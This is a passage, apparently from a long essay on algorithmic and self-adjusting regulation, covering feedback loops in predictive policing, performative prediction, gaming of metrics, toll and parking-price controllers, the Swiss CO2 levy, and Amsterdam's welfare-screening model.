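Police also receive reports from the public, which arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run split when the system uses both kinds of data. The table below shows the formula's results for the 10% and 11% areas and for the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. For the Oakland areas, Ensign and colleagues used estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day.

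| Share going to the area with more crime | 10% and 11% areas | Two Oakland areas |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols in proportion to crime | 52.4% | 56.7% |
| Only incidents that patrols discover | 100% | 100% |
| Discovered and reported incidents, weighted equally | 53.6% | 59.9% |

Reports remove most of the error here, so "runaway" describes the mixed case poorly. But the formula assumes that the public reports crime at the same rate everywhere, and Isaac's figures give good reason to doubt this. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol itself on the Oakland data, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback when they included many reported incidents.

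Their correction discards a larger share of the incidents that police discover in places they patrol more often. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the system ignores 90% of the incidents that patrols discover there. In the other district, which gets 10% of patrols, it ignores only 10%. If crime is equal in both, the districts add incidents at rates proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, so the extra patrols give the first district no advantage. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. Incidents reported by the public do not need this filter. With this correction, the urn simulations appeared to converge on the true split, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around it.

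An agency could add this filter without access to the vendor's code, since it changes only the inputs. But the filter would not help in the 41-and-10 example, because a patrol that always goes to the district with the higher record never collects data in the second district for the filter to reweight. The agency would have to send some patrols to places with lower records, which is the exploration that the forum commenter wanted from self-adjusting law. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to reduce this kind of feedback in high-risk systems that keep learning.

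### What happened where police used such systems

In the urn model, patrols find crime but never deter it. If they did, the loop could run in the opposite direction.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides unusually good evidence on this from a US jurisdiction of more than a million people. PredPol divided the area into boxes 500 feet square and scored each one for every shift. The score combined a long-term background rate with a boost from each recent crime that faded over time, as the risk of aftershocks does after an earthquake. Officers received the 24 highest-scoring boxes in each district and were told to patrol them between calls. In November 2019 the department added two types of burglary to the inputs, which changed the list of boxes. The software kept calculating the old list in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers received with similar ones they would have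 received under the old settings.

Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime in it by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 9.3. Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved nearby. But calls about gunshots rose by more than 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 0.49, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. Traffic incidents also seemed to rise, but the evidence is weak.

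The next forecast used gunshot calls and several of the serious crimes as inputs. A patrol could therefore lower a box's future score by preventing a robbery, or raise it by prompting a gunshot call. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the system. Traffic incidents were not an input, so their rise could not feed back into the scores. A department that added them might create the loop that Ensign and colleagues describe.

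The boxes on the list also changed. Of those that appeared on the original list at least once between May 2019 and March 2020, nearly half did so on fewer than six day shifts. This is hard to reconcile with patrols returning to one spot indefinitely, although the boxes are small and could have moved around within the same few neighbourhoods. Jabri had no data on where officers went and inferred their presence from the lists. A randomised trial in Philadelphia (Ratcliffe, 2020) also suggests that patrols deter crime. Marked-car patrols in predicted areas reduced property crime, but the small size of the areas made it hard to reach statistical significance.

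A system that deters crime may still treat people unfairly. Jabri found that arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the predicted areas, with no proportional fall for Black people. An earlier trial in Los Angeles alternated between maps drawn by human analysts and maps from the algorithm. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, each racial group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Police made more arrests at the algorithm's locations, but not once the higher crime there was taken into account.

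Isaac, who co-wrote the Oakland simulation on which Ensign and colleagues built, disputes this result. He recalculated the arrests per head and found that the rate for Black residents inside the predicted boxes roughly tripled in one district and rose by 122% in another. But he applied a significance test meant for counts to rates per 100,000 residents. Only 3.4% of the people in the first district were Black, so the conversion could make a handful of arrests look like strong evidence. The trial also compared one day's arrests with another's, and did not track how the forecasts changed as the arrests fed back into the data.

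Evidence on long-run effects comes mainly from simulations. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing using Baltimore's crime records. It compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many recent crimes. Both methods produced feedback. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but in every scenario that used it, police became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods relative to crime. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol shifted policing towards Black neighbourhoods over time, while with records of all crimes it usually shifted policing towards white ones. The imbalance sometimes shrank and then grew again as the location of reported crime changed, whereas in the simple urn model with unequal crime, policing concentrates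 steadily in one area. The simulation did not include deterrence, so it cannot show how these tendencies would combine with the effect Jabri measured.

Some feedback loops never closed because police did not act on the predictions. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) could not establish whether officers spent their free patrol time in the areas PredPol flagged, and few police departments answered the question. Route Fifty's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) reports that officials in Plainfield, New Jersey, said they had never used their system to direct patrols. The monitoring software had tagged police cars as visiting predicted locations, but the officials attributed this to coincidence in a small town.

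The field evidence is therefore much stronger for the model's premise, that acting on a forecast changes the next set of records, than for its prediction that patrols will end up in one place. I expect the feedback loop to be strongest for offences that officers discover themselves, such as drug possession, and weaker or reversed for offences that victims report reliably and patrols deter.

### Predictions that change what they predict

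Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of this kind of feedback. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. When a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. By contrast, a forecast of a traffic jam makes the jam less likely if drivers avoid that road.

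In ordinary machine learning, programmers look for the model with the smallest error on a fixed distribution of data, meaning a fixed pattern of cases and outcomes. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution that results from using that model. Engineers commonly respond to shifting data by retraining. They fit a new model to D(θ), deploy it, collect the changed data and fit again.

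Suppose a bank sorts applicants into a risky half and a safe half. With these invented figures, the chance of default in the risky half is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50%:

actual default rate = 70% + 0.2 × (forecast − 50%)

The bank first forecasts a default rate of 70%, and 74% default. It retrains and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 75%, where forecast and outcome agree. The safe half has a base rate of 30%, and its forecasts fall toward 25% in the same way. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it has produced returns the same model.

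A stable model is not necessarily the best one, even at prediction. In this example, the average squared error is 0.1875 at the stable point. Forecasts of 83% and 17% would reduce it to about 0.1833. These forecasts are too extreme, since about 77% and 23% would actually default, but they move the two groups' default rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. The performative optimum is the group of settings with the lowest error on the data those settings produce.

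A legislature that wanted fewer defaults would not want either model. Forecasting a 30% default rate for the risky half, and charging them accordingly, would reduce their actual default rate to 66%. But that forecast would be very inaccurate, so a system scored on accuracy would move away from it. The optimum would match the law's purpose only if the objective function counted defaults instead of forecasting errors.

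Retraining does not always settle at a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, a bowl with no flat bottom) and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. Otherwise it can fail to converge, which is also a risk with simple formulas that act on delayed measurements. Under related conditions, every stable point lies close to the optimum. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable points can be far from optimal, and develop methods that search for the optimum directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that there can be several stable points, so the result of retraining may depend on where it began.

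The 41-and-10 patrol has also reached a kind of stable point, since any new data would send it back to the same district. It does not quite fit the theory, because its records accumulate daily, while Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same distribution. In both cases, the practical danger is that officials who see forecasts match results month after month have good reason to think the system is working.

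### Goodhart's law and strategic classification

People often try to influence a measurement once it determines how much they pay or whether an inspector visits. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Isaac quotes a complaint from 1941 that police departments tended to "report those facts which show a good administrative record".

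A measure can also improve because its operators chose something easier to measure. Isaac quotes Cathy O'Neil's account of police in Kent, England, who included nuisance offences in PredPol's data. Patrolling the predicted squares then proved ten times as efficient as patrolling at random. O'Neil thinks this is because a drunk returns to the same wall every day, whereas a burglar moves around to avoid the police. Kent later cancelled its contract and, according to Wilding and Burgess, said it had been "challenging" to show that the program reduced crime.

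Strategic classification is the mathematical study of people who change their recorded characteristics to get a better decision from a known rule. Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. In many of its models, a person changes a characteristic when the benefit of a better result is greater than the burden of making the change.

A regulated firm can spend money on a real improvement or only on a better number. Suppose a road authority uses hard braking as a proxy for dangerous driving, and gives haulage firms a $4,000 annual discount if their trucks record fewer than five episodes of it per 1,000 km. A firm that records eight can train its drivers for $3,000, which reduces both the braking and the crashes, or pay a mechanic $200 to loosen the sensors, which reduces only the recorded braking. Training leaves the firm $1,000 better off and tampering leaves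 it $3,800 better off, so a firm that cares only about money will tamper.

Suppose the authority now audits one firm in ten and fines tampering $30,000. The expected fine of $3,000 raises the cost of tampering to $3,200, which makes training $200 cheaper. If the discount were only $2,500, the firm would neither train nor tamper. Honest improvement has to cost less than both cheating and the reward.

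A self-adjusting rule could make matters worse. Recorded braking falls in the same way whether firms train their drivers or tamper with their sensors, so the software might treat five episodes as easy to achieve and lower the threshold to four. Firms that left their sensors alone would then lose the discount, while firms that loosened them would keep it. The authority can tell the two groups apart only with evidence from outside the score, such as hospital records of crashes or a surprise inspection. A fall in braking with no fall in injuries would suggest tampering, although it could also mean that braking was a poor proxy for safety from the start.

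Pentland and Mahari face a harder version of this in their proposal on money laundering, because criminals hide and nobody knows how many suspicious transactions go unreported. They suggest planting test cases to see whether the system catches a given type of behaviour. When police break up a criminal organisation, its past transactions could also serve as a test. Both checks are sensible, but the second covers only the criminals police managed to catch, who may be the less careful ones. Another metric they mention, the fraction of reports that lead to the discovery of a crime, would be easy to game, because a bank could score 100% by reporting one obvious case and ignoring everything else.

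### Social machines

Some systems are designed to depend on people responding to a score. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, define a social machine as a system in which people and technical devices together perform a task that no single part could easily do alone. Assembly lines and post offices are examples. The people in a social machine, whom they call participants, need not know its overall purpose.

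Some social machines give participants direct instructions, while others let them pursue their own aims under rules that turn their actions into something useful. The ESP game, for example, showed the same picture to two strangers and rewarded them for typing the same word. Its designers calculated that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month, and the players needed no motive beyond enjoying the guessing. Bidders on eBay similarly set prices while trying to buy things.

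The algorithmic regulation O'Reilly proposed would use this second design on citizens. He praised ride-hailing apps because passengers rate their drivers and "drivers who provide poor service are eliminated". The app's operator collects the ratings, turns them into a score and attaches consequences to it, and drivers adjust their behaviour to protect their income. The operator does not have to define good driving or send out inspectors. Cristianini and Scantamburlo argue that companies had already built all the necessary parts, including identification, tracking, scoring and automatic rewards, and that China's government was trying to apply them to a whole society through its social credit plans. Their argument is about what is technically possible, and most of their working examples come from business.

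They also warn that a social machine can act as an autonomous agent, steering towards its own target whether or not that target matches the collective good. The driver's rating shows how this could happen without any cheating. A driver can raise it by braking gently, offering free water or speeding when a passenger is late for a flight. The passenger may be equally grateful for all three, but a pedestrian put at risk by the speeding cannot rate the driver.

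## Rules that adjust by a published formula

A self-adjusting rule can surprise the people who wrote it even when the whole formula is public, the data are accurate and nobody manipulates them. The numbers the rule produces depend on how people respond to it and may not appear anywhere in the statute.

How far those numbers can stray depends on whether the law contains a trigger or a controller. A trigger has the form "if X happens, rule Y applies", so legislators write every version of the rule in advance and events determine which one applies. A controller is a feedback loop that changes the rule by an amount that depends on the gap between the result and its target, much as O'Reilly's central bankers change interest rates. Legislators write the method for calculating these changes, but they don't write the resulting numbers in advance.

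### Triggers and contingent statutes

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, a commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes using triggers to regulate AI before anyone knows what it will do. Legislators can't tell whether AI will destroy jobs or create them, so he proposes passing laws for both cases now. Mounting job losses would trigger extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage, while job growth would trigger better sick leave and lower corporate subsidies. He compares the structure to a decision tree and adds sliding scales, such as a tax on the wealthy that rises automatically with income inequality. If the tax reduced inequality, that scale would work as a controller, because each year's rate would depend on the effect of earlier rates.

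Skladany expects three benefits. Governments could act before a problem grows, politicians could debate AI without committing to one forecast, and AI companies would know in advance which rules follow from which events. Several companies have already promised specific safety measures if their models gain certain capabilities. He finds these promises insufficient because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties and leave the decision to private companies.

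Skladany also reassures legislators that they could change the adaptive rules at any time, which weakens the benefit to companies, because a company can plan around a trigger only if it trusts the next legislature to leave it alone. He also leaves the employment threshold blank. If the statute counted all job losses, an ordinary recession would set off the measures meant for AI. If it counted only jobs lost to AI, somebody would have to decide why each employer had cut staff, and the trigger would no longer be automatic.

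A trigger can also switch itself off. Suppose a wage subsidy applies whenever unemployment is above 6%, and it lowers unemployment by half a point. At 6.2%, the subsidy starts and brings the rate down to 5.7%. The subsidy then ends, and the rate returns to 6.2%. Drafters can prevent this by setting a second, lower threshold for ending the subsidy, such as 5%.

### Switzerland's CO2 levy

Switzerland has used a series of emissions triggers to set its levy on heating oil, natural gas and other fuels burned for heat. Parliament set the levy at 36 francs per tonne of CO2 in the *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2011), and allowed the Federal Council, the Swiss government, to raise it to as much as 120 francs if emissions missed interim targets. The government then set the thresholds and rates in Article 94 of the *Ordinance of 30 November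 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2012).

The table compares these thresholds with the emissions in *Emissionen von Treibhausgasen nach CO2-Gesetz und Übereinkommen von Paris* (2026), a statistical report from the federal environment office (BAFU). All percentages are relative to 1990.

| Year measured | Thresholds in the ordinance | Emissions, corrected for weather | Emissions, uncorrected | Resulting levy |
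|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 60 francs above 79% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 60 francs from 2014 |
| 2014 | 72 francs above 76%, 84 above 78% | 79.0% | 69.0% | 84 francs from 2016 |
| 2016 | 96 francs above 73%, 120 above 76% | 75.5% | 74.7% | 96 francs from 2018 |
| 2020 | 120 francs above 67% | 69.5% | 61.1% | 120 francs from 2022 |

BAFU revises its figures for past years when its methods change, so officials may have used slightly different figures at the time. For the last step, Swissinfo's *Swiss narrowly miss CO2 emission targets* reported that emissions had fallen 31% from 1990, short of the required 33%.

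The thresholds left little room for surprise, because the ordinance never set more than two possible increases at once. The correction for weather had a larger effect than a casual reader would expect. People burn less fuel in a mild winter, so officials estimate what emissions would have been in comparable weather and test that figure against the thresholds. Without this correction, the levy would not have risen in 2016 or 2022. Article 94 mentions only "the CO2 emissions from thermal fuels", so a reader who applied it to the official emissions total could have predicted the wrong levy.

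BAFU (2021) explains that the government fixed the steps in advance so that households and businesses could plan and invest with some security. But the government added the last step on 25 November 2020, only five weeks before the end of the year whose emissions would determine whether it applied. Fuel users had more than a year's notice of the possible price but almost no time to avoid it by burning less.

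The levy has now reached the maximum set by parliament. The customs office's notice *Rückerstattung der CO2-Abgabe* (BAZG, 2026) still gives the rate as 120 francs, and according to BAFU's *CO₂ statistics* (2026), current law provides for no further increase. The levy is therefore a fixed rule again. Climate Action Tracker's *Policies action* (2022) notes that the government's next draft kept the same maximum after a revised CO2 Act was rejected.

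Weather-corrected emissions from these fuels had fallen to 56.7% of their 1990 level by 2024. But the environment minister, Albert Rösti, says in blue News' *Rösti* (2026) that Switzerland will have difficulty meeting its overall climate target for 2030. Michel's *Rösti no longer wants to refund CO2 taxes* (2026) reports that Rösti plans to replace the levy with emissions trading from 2030.

### Why a simple toll can overshoot

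The Swiss levy could only rise, but a controller that can move in both directions may swing up and down, even when its formula is one line long.

Imagine a road that carries 3,000 − 200 × toll vehicles an hour, so that each extra dollar keeps 200 drivers away. The legislature wants 2,000 vehicles an hour and enacts this formula, which the road authority applies once a week:

next toll = present toll + k × (traffic − 2,000)

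As in the speed-limit loop, *k* is the gain. A toll of $5 brings exactly 2,000 vehicles, and the formula then does not change it. The authority starts at $2, which brings 2,600 vehicles.

| k | First four tolls | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | $2.00, $3.50, $4.25, $4.63 | Rises smoothly towards $5 |
| 0.005 | $2.00, $5.00, $5.00, $5.00 | Reaches $5 in one step |
| 0.009 | $2.00, $7.40, $3.08, $6.54 | Swings around $5 and settles slowly |
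| 0.011 | $2.00, $8.60, $0.68, $10.18 | Swings further from $5 each time |

To see why, look at the gap between the toll and $5. A toll that is $1 too low brings 200 vehicles too many, so the formula raises it by 200*k* dollars. In general:

next gap = (1 − 200k) × present gap

The gap shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so 200*k* must lie between 0 and 2, and the gain *k* between 0 and 0.01. With *k* = 0.009, the multiplier is −0.8. The toll overshoots every week, but by 20% less than the week before, and after ten changes it is still 32 cents from $5. With *k* = 0.011, the multiplier is −1.2, and the swings grow by 20% a week. After reaching $10.18, the toll would fall to −$1.22, which means the authority would pay each driver $1.22.

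Limiting the toll to between $0 and $10 would prevent the negative toll but not the swings. The toll would eventually alternate between $0 and $10, and traffic between 3,000 and 1,000 vehicles an hour. Average traffic would be 2,000, so an annual report that gave only the average would show the road exactly on target.

Anyone could work all this out in advance from the formula and the number 200. But the statute specifies only *k*. Engineers have to estimate how many drivers each dollar deters, and that number can change. If *k* is 0.0075 and each dollar deters 200 drivers, the gap halves each week. If a new railway then gives commuters an alternative, so that each dollar deters 400 drivers, the same formula doubles the gap each week, without any change to the law.

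Late data have a similar effect. Suppose the traffic count arrives a week late, so the authority adjusts this week's toll using last week's traffic. With *k* = 0.006 and fresh data, the toll goes from $2.00 to $5.60, $4.88 and $5.02. With late data, it also goes to $5.60, but the next calculation still uses the traffic from the $2.00 toll and adds another $3.60, raising the toll to $9.20. The toll then falls to $8.48, $3.44 and −$0.74, and later swings are even larger.

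With a one-week delay, the next gap equals the present gap minus 200*k* times the previous one. If the gap is multiplied by some number *z* each week, then *z*² = *z* − 200*k*. When 200*k* is above ¼, the solutions are complex numbers, which means the gap swings. Their size is the square root of 200*k*, so the swings shrink only if 200*k* is below 1. When 200*k* is below ¼, the gap shrinks without swinging. The delay therefore halves the largest safe gain from 0.01 to 0.005. At 0.006 the square root is about 1.10, so the swings grow by roughly 10% a week. A budget cut that slowed the traffic count could make a stable toll unstable.

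Drafters can guard against both problems by setting a low gain. A *k* of 0.0025 is safe with fresh or late data, and would still be safe with fresh data if drivers became three times as responsive. But a low gain makes the rule slow to respond when conditions really change.

### San Francisco's parking meters

San Francisco chose a slow formula. In 2011 the city began SFpark, a pilot programme that varied the price of street parking by block and time of day. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, put a sensor in each space and aimed to keep between 60% and 80% of the spaces on a block occupied, so that drivers could usually find one. A presentation by SFpark gives the whole adjustment rule, which the agency applied every six to eight weeks:

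| Occupancy of the block | Change in hourly price |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | +$0.25 |
| 60–80% | None |
| 30–60% | −$0.25 |
| 0–30% | −$0.50 |

The price is unlikely to swing up and down under this rule, because the steps are small and the price doesn't change while occupancy is within a target band 20 points wide. *Getting the Prices Right* (2017) analysed more than 5,000 changes in price and occupancy from the first year and found an average price elasticity of −0.4, meaning that a 10% price rise went with a 4% fall in occupancy. By a rough calculation at that rate, a block that is 90% full at $2.00 would be about 86% full at $2.25, 82% at $2.50 and 78% at $2.75. The block would enter the target band after three changes, or about five months, and no single step would come close to jumping across it.

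The average meter price fell by 1% in the first year, although many people would expect such a programme to raise prices. By August 2013, after two years, the average price had fallen by 4%, and 62% of blocks were in the target range, according to Access Magazine. A third of the blocks that had started too full or too empty had moved into the range.

Millard-Ball, Weinberger and Hampshire (2013) doubt that the price changes caused the improvement, even though the programme looks like a working feedback loop. They were responding to Gregory Pierce and Donald Shoup's research on the programme's effects, which includes *Pricing Parking by Demand* (2013). Suppose a block is unusually full for two months because a nearby shop is holding a sale. The formula raises the price, the sale ends and occupancy falls back to normal. The price rise seems to have worked, although drivers may have ignored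 it. Statisticians call this kind of return to normal reversion to the mean.

Millard-Ball and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. A block that is 79% full and one that is 81% full are nearly alike, but the formula raises the price only on the second. The researchers found no evidence that individual price changes affected occupancy in the short run, and concluded that, after one year, fluctuations in demand might be influencing prices more than prices were influencing short-run demand. Several price rises together could still change where people park, and the researchers thought it too soon for firm conclusions about the programme. The risk for a legislature is that a loop can follow its published formula exactly and produce reports of steady progress, yet have little effect on what it is supposed to control.

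Some changes in demand were too brief for the formula to handle. Shoup mentions road closures, shop sales and the Christmas season in Streetsblog's *Donald Shoup Breaks Down Two Years of Data From Groundbreaking SFpark* (2013). The formula adjusted prices only every six to eight weeks, so it could not respond to a single baseball game. The agency instead set special prices near the stadium for home games.

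The agency's appointed board, not an elected legislature, adopted demand-responsive pricing as a continuing programme on 5 December 2017, according to SFMTA. At the last adjustment before that decision, the agency left the price unchanged at 81% of the meters in the pilot areas. It expected the expanded programme to be revenue neutral. According to the Parking Reform Atlas, motorcycle meters follow a similar rule, with prices changing in steps of 10 cents up to a maximum of one-fifth of the highest car rate.

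### Virginia's Interstate 66

The day before the board's vote in San Francisco, Virginia's transport department opened express lanes on about 10 miles of Interstate 66, between the ring road around Washington, D.C., and the city. Cars with two or more people could use the lanes free at peak times, and solo drivers could pay a toll. The department also ended an exemption for hybrid cars and lengthened the restricted hours. The next day, the toll reached $40. According to WGBH's *How much would you pay to avoid traffic jams on your daily* (2017), the toll changes every six minutes with demand, to keep traffic moving at 45 miles an hour or faster.

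The toll peaked at $34.50 on the first morning (Lazo, 2017, *I-66 express lanes debut with $34.50 toll, among highest in US*) and at $40 on the second (Brasuell, 2017, *New Tolls on I-66 in Virginia Hit $40 on Day Two*). By Thursday, 16 lawmakers were demanding an end to the tolls and a return to the old carpool lanes. State senator Chap Petersen said that he and his colleagues had not expected such high tolls and that "nobody foresaw this happening" (Fox 5 DC, *I-66 TOLLS*). He said they would not have protested a $4 toll. Another senator, Jennifer Wexton, recalled a promise that the highest toll would be $17 for a round trip (*A $40 toll to drive 10 Miles?*, 2017). That is $8.50 each way, less than a quarter of the second morning's peak.

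Petersen also complained that the tolls had come before the road improvements, which he said reversed the order lawmakers had agreed on with the governor in 2016. Matt LeTourneau, a county supervisor, suggested in Streetsblog's *The Lesson of $40 Highway Tolls in Virginia* (2017) that lawmakers might have decided differently about the project if they had known the prices.

The invented toll formula shows how a stable rule can produce such a price. If each extra dollar deterred 50 drivers instead of 200, the toll needed to bring traffic down to 2,000 vehicles would be $20 instead of $5. The target and the formula would be the same, and the toll would settle without swings. Lawmakers also could not have predicted the $40 toll on Interstate 66 from a published equation alone, because the price depended on how many solo drivers would pay to use the road at eight in the morning.

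The surprise in Virginia therefore came mainly from demand, although the peaks alone don't prove it. The first morning's peak was brief, and a formula with too high a gain can also produce brief peaks. But high tolls at the height of the commute on two successive mornings look more like the result of heavy demand than of an unstable formula. State officials expected prices to fall once drivers adjusted their habits.

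The legislature would have needed to enact a maximum toll to make the $17 promise legally binding. With that cap, the lanes would probably have slowed below 45 miles an hour on any morning when $8.50 each way deterred too few drivers. The law could guarantee a price or a speed, but not both. A month after the opening, the tolls were still uncapped, and Dawid (2018), in *Dynamic Tolling Done Right*, praised the department for letting the system work as intended.

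## Rules adjusted by machine learning

If a toll comes from a one-line formula, anyone with the traffic counts can recompute it. Machine learning instead derives the formula from data. Engineers choose a general form with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer searches for the values that score best. A large model can have millions of parameters, and nobody sets them individually.

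The best-documented public systems use machine learning to decide whom to check, while the legal rules stay fixed. Most of the evidence on machine learning that sets the rule itself comes from simulations.

### Learning from past cases

In supervised learning, the computer starts with past cases whose outcomes people have recorded. Each recorded outcome is a label. Imagine a road agency that wants to predict which trucks will fail a safety inspection. Its files give the age of 5,000 trucks, their past violations and a label, "failed" or "passed". An engineer picks this form:

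chance of failing = S(a + b × age + c × violations)

S is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the parameters. The loss function, also called a cost function, sets the penalty for error. A common one is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to what happened. A truck that failed adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a 90% chance of failing, and 1.61 if the model gave it a 20% chance. The computer changes *a*, *b* and *c* in small steps until the average loss stops falling.

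The fitted model gives each new truck a score, such as 0.35, and the agency needs a threshold to decide which trucks to inspect. If an unnecessary inspection costs $300 and a missed unsafe truck costs $1,200, an inspection is worthwhile when 1,200 × score is greater than 300 × (1 − score), which is true for any score above 0.2. If a missed truck cost only $300, the threshold would be 0.5. Officials have to supply these dollar values, since the computer finds only *a*, *b* and *c*.

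The labels also limit what the model can learn. If an inspector passed a dangerous truck after a careless look, the model learns that trucks like it are safe.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a supervised model called Smart Check to screen applications for welfare benefits. Caseworkers already read every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher proportion that found errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

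Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score.

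The training cases differed greatly from ordinary applications. Officials had labelled more than half of them as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the population on benefits. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

A model's error rates can look tolerable in one population and terrible in another. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model:

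| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

These figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation, and that the model flagged about 44% of those. Suppose the model had the same error rates among 1,000 Dutch applicants of whom only 70 merited investigation. It would correctly flag about 31 people and wrongly flag about 240, so nearly nine in ten flags would be mistakes.

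The table also shows why the city had trouble defining fairness. Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong. The city wanted to spread needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. But if wrong flags of non-Dutch applicants fell to 13.7% of the group and correct flags stayed the same, only 27.9% of their flags would be wrong, compared with 39.6% for Dutch applicants. Dutch applicants could then complain that their flags were less reliable. When the share of applicants who should be flagged differs between groups, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy all of these definitions of fairness at once.

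Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Nationality was not an input, so other characteristics probably acted as proxies for it. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

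The data scientists then changed how much weight each past case had in training. They gave cases that merited investigation less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for cases that did not. In tests, the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

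In a live pilot in 2023, the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but each was about as likely to find a problem as under the old process. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. A higher threshold could have reduced investigations but would not obviously have removed the new bias. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the pilot.

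The safeguards around the model limited the damage. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the tool, one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third decided on benefits. The model could therefore cause a needless investigation or a delay, but it could not refuse anyone money. The entry still says the model judges applications better than staff, although it was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot failed to show this.

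A committee of benefit recipients and advocates had told the city in March 2022 to stop, arguing that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when, by its estimate, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This objection did not depend on the model's accuracy, and reweighting the model could not have answered it.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Amsterdam's officials were cautious partly because of a national scandal. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people who claimed childcare benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center, over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

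Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that scored applications for risk and treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials then reviewed the applications with high scores. The tax authority does not seem to have published the model's error rates, so outsiders can't calculate how many families a neutral selection method would have spared.

The model influenced whom officials examined, but not how much parents had to repay for a mistake. If parents could not document a small part of their own contribution to childcare, the tax authority could demand back the whole year's benefit. The Council of State, the court of last resort in these cases, accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the failures extended to ministers, parliament and the courts.

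If officials had selected families by lottery under the same recovery rules, the burden would have fallen less heavily on migrants, but a missing receipt could still have ruined a family. With the same biased model and proportionate recovery, migrants would still have faced more checks, but most small errors would have led to small debts. The discrimination came partly from the model, so a more accurate model would have corrected only part of it. The size of the debts came from the law and the officials and judges who applied it, which a more accurate model would not have changed.

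### Frozen, retrained and self-updating models

Amnesty called the childcare model "self-learning". People use that label for systems whose parameters change at very different times:

| Kind of model | When its parameters change | What a test before launch covers |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Only when staff replace the model | The model in use, but not changes in the population |
| Retrained at intervals | When staff fit it to newer cases | The first version, so staff must test each later one |
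| Updating in use | After each case or batch of cases, without a separate decision | The starting version and the method of updating |

A frozen model can still produce different scores every day because its inputs change. In the truck example, another violation raises a truck's score, but *a*, *b* and *c* stay the same, so new data would not change how the model relates violations to risk.

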